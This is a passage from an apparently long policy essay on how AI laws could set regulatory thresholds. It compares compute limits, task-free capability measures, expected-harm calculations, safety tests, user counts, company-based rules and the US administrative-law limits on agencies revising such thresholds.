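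Meta avoided the law for Facebook's Marketplace by changing whom the service served. The Commission had used "power sellers" as a proxy to count the businesses on Marketplace, but this proxy stopped working when Meta limited how many items each user could list at the end of July 2023. The Commission designated Marketplace five weeks later anyway, relying on data from the previous three years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that the General Court annulled this designation in June 2026 because the Commission had not properly explained how businesses could still use Marketplace after the change.

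By then, the Commission had already taken Marketplace off the list. Hirst (2025) reports that Meta removed more than 150,000 EU sellers shortly before it asked the Commission to reconsider. According to a Council of the European Union document, Meta made that request in March 2024, and the Commission found fewer than 10,000 business users for 2024 and ended the designation in April 2025. Marketplace stopped being the kind of service the law was meant to cover if the businesses really left, but only the count changed if many of them carried on as private sellers. An AI regulator would likewise have to decide whether the change was real whenever a model's score fell after an update, and under the General Court's reasoning it could not simply rely on the old score.

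### Where the comparisons fail

One difference is that AI test scores can rise faster than regulators in other fields have introduced or revised their rules. Europe phased in its on-road tests over about four years, whereas the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% in just over five months. The U.S. government revised its chip rule after only a year, but even that would have been slow by comparison.

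Emissions tests also measure harm more directly than capability tests do. Nitrogen oxides are themselves the pollutant, so a car that emits less of them does less damage. Most customers find an AI model's capability useful, but a few could use it to cause harm. In this respect, a capability trigger resembles the size thresholds for banks and platforms more than an emissions limit.

The most important difference from these other fields is that AI capability has no agreed unit. Zalando and the Commission disagreed about which visitors to count, but both were counting people. MTOPS and its replacement both counted operations per second, so officials could roughly convert an old limit into the new unit. Nitrogen oxides are measured in milligrams both in the laboratory and on the motorway, so researchers could say that a Volkswagen emitted 35 times the limit.

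Describing one score as a multiple of another makes no sense for a capability index. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 (150) seems 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130). If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would seem 67% more capable, though neither model had changed. A regulator can multiply an emissions limit by a conformity factor of 2.1 because zero means no emissions. The zero on a capability index is arbitrary, so a regulator could not multiply a capability threshold in the same way.

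Empowerment and compression are both measured in bits and have a true zero. But a bit of control over an imitation website and a bit saved in encoding a news article measure different things, and no formula converts either into capability or danger. When two laboratories disagree about a car's emissions, they can check their instruments against a gas sample of known composition. No AI model has a known amount of capability against which to check a measure in the same way. The reference models that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose show only whether another model does better or worse on particular tests, so a developer could challenge its classification by disputing the choice of tests as well as the score.

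## How a task-free measure could fit into a rule

Every measure compared so far fails at least one of the seven tests, and companies that want to avoid legal duties will look for the weak point in any measure a law adopts. How much this matters depends on what the law uses the measure for. A score may be too unreliable to decide which models need a licence, but good enough to decide which ones a regulator examines next.

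### Five possible roles

In the simplest design, the measure is the sole trigger, and the rule's duties apply to every model above the threshold. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 20 of them warrant oversight. A test that is right 90% of the time for both groups flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 18 of the other 180. Half of the 36 covered models should not be covered, because so few models warrant oversight in the first place.

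A law could instead apply the test only to models above a compute threshold. Suppose 40 of the 200 models are above the threshold, including 19 of the 20 that warrant oversight. The test correctly flags about 17 of those 19 and wrongly flags about 2 of the other 21. Compared with testing all 200 models, the regulator misses one more model that warrants oversight but avoids imposing unwarranted duties on 16 developers.

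The compute filter gets worse as algorithms improve. If only 14 of the 20 models were above the compute threshold, the two stages together would miss 7.

| | Tests run | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 200 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Filter that keeps 19 of the 20, then test | 40 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Filter that keeps 14 of the 20, then test | 40 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

These figures assume that the test is equally accurate on every model, but the harmless models above a compute threshold are probably the hardest to classify because they are large and often capable. If the test misclassified 30% of the 21 harmless models above the better filter, it would flag 6 of them instead of 2.

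A regulator could also test the models below the filter and treat a high score as an alert that triggers a closer examination but imposes no duties. With the better filter, only one of those 160 models warrants oversight. The test would flag about 17, so at $1 million per examination the regulator would spend about $17 million to find at most one model. With the worse filter, the test would flag about 21, including 5 of the 6 that warrant oversight, at about $4 million for each one found. The alert is therefore more useful when compute is a worse guide to which models warrant oversight. Compression is cheap enough for this role, at less than a dollar per model.

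In Europe, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold could use a low score to rebut the presumption in Article 51. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes rebuttal as showing that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In the example, the test would clear 19 of the 21 harmless models above the better filter, along with 2 of the 19 that warrant oversight. But a developer can choose what evidence to submit. If it ran the test three times, with independent errors, and submitted only the lowest score, a model that warrants oversight would have a 27% chance of escaping it instead of 10%. The regulator should therefore run the test itself or require the developer to submit every result.

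Regulators could also use the measure to update the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system that could halt training runs above a compute limit. The paper rejects capability tests as the main trigger because no test covers dangers that nobody has foreseen. But it would use broad tests to adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needs 0.60 bits per character, and a later one matches it with 4 × 10²⁴. The regulator would lower the threshold to 4 × 10²⁴, or further, since the paper recommends a substantial safety margin.

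Compression would work better in this role than as a trigger. The yardstick is used to compare models of different sizes and years, where compression tracks capability best, and the two models being compared can encode the same text. A developer that hid an efficient model would only delay the update until a rival matched it. The main weakness is that a base model's score does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning or distillation, so the updated threshold would still be too high for models that get most of their ability from those methods.

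### ESM3 and the gap between general ability and danger

A model can be dangerous in one field without being capable in general. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, may be an example. A user enters partial information about a protein, such as some of its amino acids, its shape or its function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. This could help researchers develop vaccines but might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

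In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should place ESM3 under the AI Act's strictest duties for models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. Small improvements at several steps multiply. To use invented numbers, if an attacker had a 50% chance at each of the seven steps, the whole attack would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 75% would increase that to 4%. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on ESM3's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

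The AI Act probably does not cover ESM3. Only a general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk, and under the Commission's guidelines, the signs of a general-purpose model are training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language. ESM3 generates proteins rather than language, and its reported training compute of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP is also well below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can designate models below that threshold, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose.

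Qureshi and colleagues attribute the 1.07 × 10²⁴ figure to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. But at six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size on 771 billion tokens takes only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. The reported figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if training went over the data a little more than twice. The small version would then fall below even the 10²³ threshold that the guidelines use and that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. A compute threshold at that level would cover the large version, which users can reach only through a service that filters requests, but not the small version, which anyone can copy and modify.

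The task-free measures would do no better. ESM3 can't browse an imitation website or play a game, and it does not assign probabilities to English text. A compression test on protein sequences would show its strength, but a regulator would have to suspect that proteins mattered before running one, and the score would not distinguish vaccine design from weapon design. Specialised models therefore need their own rule, whichever general measure a law adopts.

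Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, revise its guidelines, or, as they prefer, do both. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be classified as posing systemic risk, or the EU could add biological models to its export control list. Amending the Act would take much longer than revising the guidelines, but it would remove the assumption that only a general model can be dangerous.

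### Thresholds derived from expected harm

Another approach starts from the harm a law is meant to prevent and works back to a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack:

Expected harm = N × P × H

The total harm per year is N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per success. The harm due to AI is the total with the model minus the total without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, the total becomes $300 million, of which $200 million is due to the model. The result is then adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model.

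For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. They set the limit at $1 billion, a figure taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. To stay below it, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

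The dollar figures are very uncertain. The $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves. The main estimate does not account for defenders' use of AI. SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of attacks, most of them small. But unlike a capability score, the calculation shows that the same model can be acceptable inside a company and unacceptable on the open market.

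Their proposed cyber threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would meet it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using at most 100 million tokens, with a success rate distinguishably above zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. To keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the success rate's confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success is enough, no matter how many runs fail. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of meeting the threshold in ten runs.

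They could not set a threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that N, P and H all have to come from expert judgment, and there is no test of the whole process that several companies have validated. The method therefore works worst for one of the dangers legislators fear most. The method would be even harder to apply to a task-free measure, because someone would have to know how much each bit of empowerment or compression raises N or P.

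For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues use a general measure and drop the harm calculation. Their threshold is met when progress on a capability index runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score of the company's best model rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

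The index's arbitrary zero does not matter for this use, because subtracting 100 from every score would not change either rate of progress or the ratio between them. A task-free measure could be used the same way if equal steps on it meant roughly equal progress. It would not show whether AI had caused the acceleration, since a developer could produce the same jump by buying far more chips.

### Safety tests

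*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a dual trigger that combines capability tests with safety tests, because high capability does not always mean high risk. Safety tests look for specific harmful behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or manipulating a user. Every general-purpose model would take a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well on the capability test or raised concerns in the quick check would go on to more expensive safety tests, as would any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

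How many models this covers depends on whether a model must trip both tests or only one. Suppose each test is right 90% of the time about the 200 models in the earlier example, with independent errors. Requiring both would catch 16 of the 20 models that warrant oversight and wrongly flag 2 others. Accepting either would catch nearly all 20 but wrongly flag 34. Vanschoren wants safety tests to catch dangerous models that are not among the most capable, which favours accepting either. But the staged testing mostly reserves those tests for capable models, which is closer to requiring both.

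A task-free measure could replace the capability test in the first stage. The safety tests would still need human-chosen tasks, and Vanschoren considers these tests immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control. Many models also get a better safety score by learning to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

### Numbers of users

Some harms depend on how many people use a model, and the model need not be especially capable to cause them. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot with a slight political bias. The bias matters little if the chatbot has a thousand users, but could affect an election if it has millions. They judge such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most advanced models, but almost certain to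 be happening already.

The AI Act allows for this criterion. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger and colleagues propose that only companies with many users report the monthly users of each model they offer, and that the regulator add up the reports for each model. A company that uses a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, may serve thousands of people but count as one user, so the operator of the final website or app would also report if it had enough users.

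Counting users can't replace a capability measure, because a user count gives no warning before release and misses both a model that a company uses only internally and one that a few attackers run on their own computers. But a capability measure misses a mediocre model with 100 million users, so the two address different risks.

### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies rather than individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators find spending easier to follow than training methods. The duties could also cover dangers that testing a single model would miss, such as algorithm theft or sabotage by an employee. Another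 of their examples is the combination of a capable agent that lacks secret information about pathogens with a weaker model that has it.

They also object to using dangerous capabilities as a trigger, because developers have a reason not to look for dangers if finding one brings new duties. This objection is strong if developers design their own tests, but weaker if every developer must run a cheap, standard test, since nobody can then avoid the result by not looking.

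A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that very few companies are large enough to try. They take under-inclusion more seriously, and concede they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. For example, ESM3's reported training compute would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, a tiny fraction of their threshold.

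A task-free measure could still be useful under such a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals, which avoids having to define a "new" model. A company could report its best compression or learning-efficiency score each quarter. With no threshold, a small measurement error would change the reported figure but not the company's legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, such as a law that covers the whole company once it has trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A capability score could replace compute as the trigger in such a law.

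### Thresholds relative to the best models

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so Maldonado urges Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, write a capability-based definition that changes with the technology. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a similar approach for Europe, where the regulator would choose a reference model and replace it as models improve.

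A relative threshold keeps the list of regulated models short, but a model can leave the list without becoming any safer. Suppose the law covers models within 10 points of the best on a capability index, and the best score rises by 16.4 points a year. A model that leads today would drop out in about seven months. If it could help someone attack a power grid before, it still could afterward, and copies of its weights might be widespread by then. A law could therefore use two thresholds on the same measure, a relative one for duties to look for new dangers and a fixed one for duties to guard against known dangers.

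The relative threshold is harder for a task-free measure to support, because the measure has to separate models close to the frontier. Compression distinguishes those models poorly, and nobody has shown that empowerment can rank them.

### Statute, regulation or technical standard

Legislators can write the threshold into the statute or leave it to an agency. A threshold in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but only the legislature can change it. An agency can draw on more expertise and act faster. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that many laws do both, with a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation.

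A statute could state which dangers the trigger addresses and allow task-free measures of general capability. A regulation could then choose the measure and the threshold, and a technical standard, perhaps from CAISI, could specify the texts, environments and software used for testing. The standard would be the easiest to revise, but a new test harness can change which models are covered, so each new edition should apply only once the regulation adopts it. Much can depend on the levels below the statute. For example, the AI Act itself is ambiguous about biological models such as ESM3, and the phrase that appears to exclude them is in non-binding guidelines.

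Other steps besides public comment can delay a U.S. agency's change to a rule. A White House office reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months, and a final rule usually takes effect 30 to 60 days after publication. Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. Congress could also set a deadline or shorten the comment period in the statute.

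A court can overturn even a quick update. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's reading, as a doctrine called *Chevron* deference then required. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright*, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was better. An agency that defined "high capability" in bits per character would face the same risk, unless Congress had expressly told it to define the term.

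Congress can't solve this by giving an agency unlimited discretion. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect the Court to become stricter. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

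The Institute for Law and AI describes a hypothetical case similar to the one a task-free measure would raise. Congress creates a licensing system and lets an agency set the "technical conditions" that define a frontier model. The agency uses compute for ten years, until a new kind of AI becomes highly capable with very little training, and then adds a capability threshold. A court could rule that Congress never clearly authorised a wider licensing system with a less objective test. The new threshold would be much easier to defend if the statute expressly allowed the agency to replace compute with a measure of general capability and specified which risks the threshold must track.
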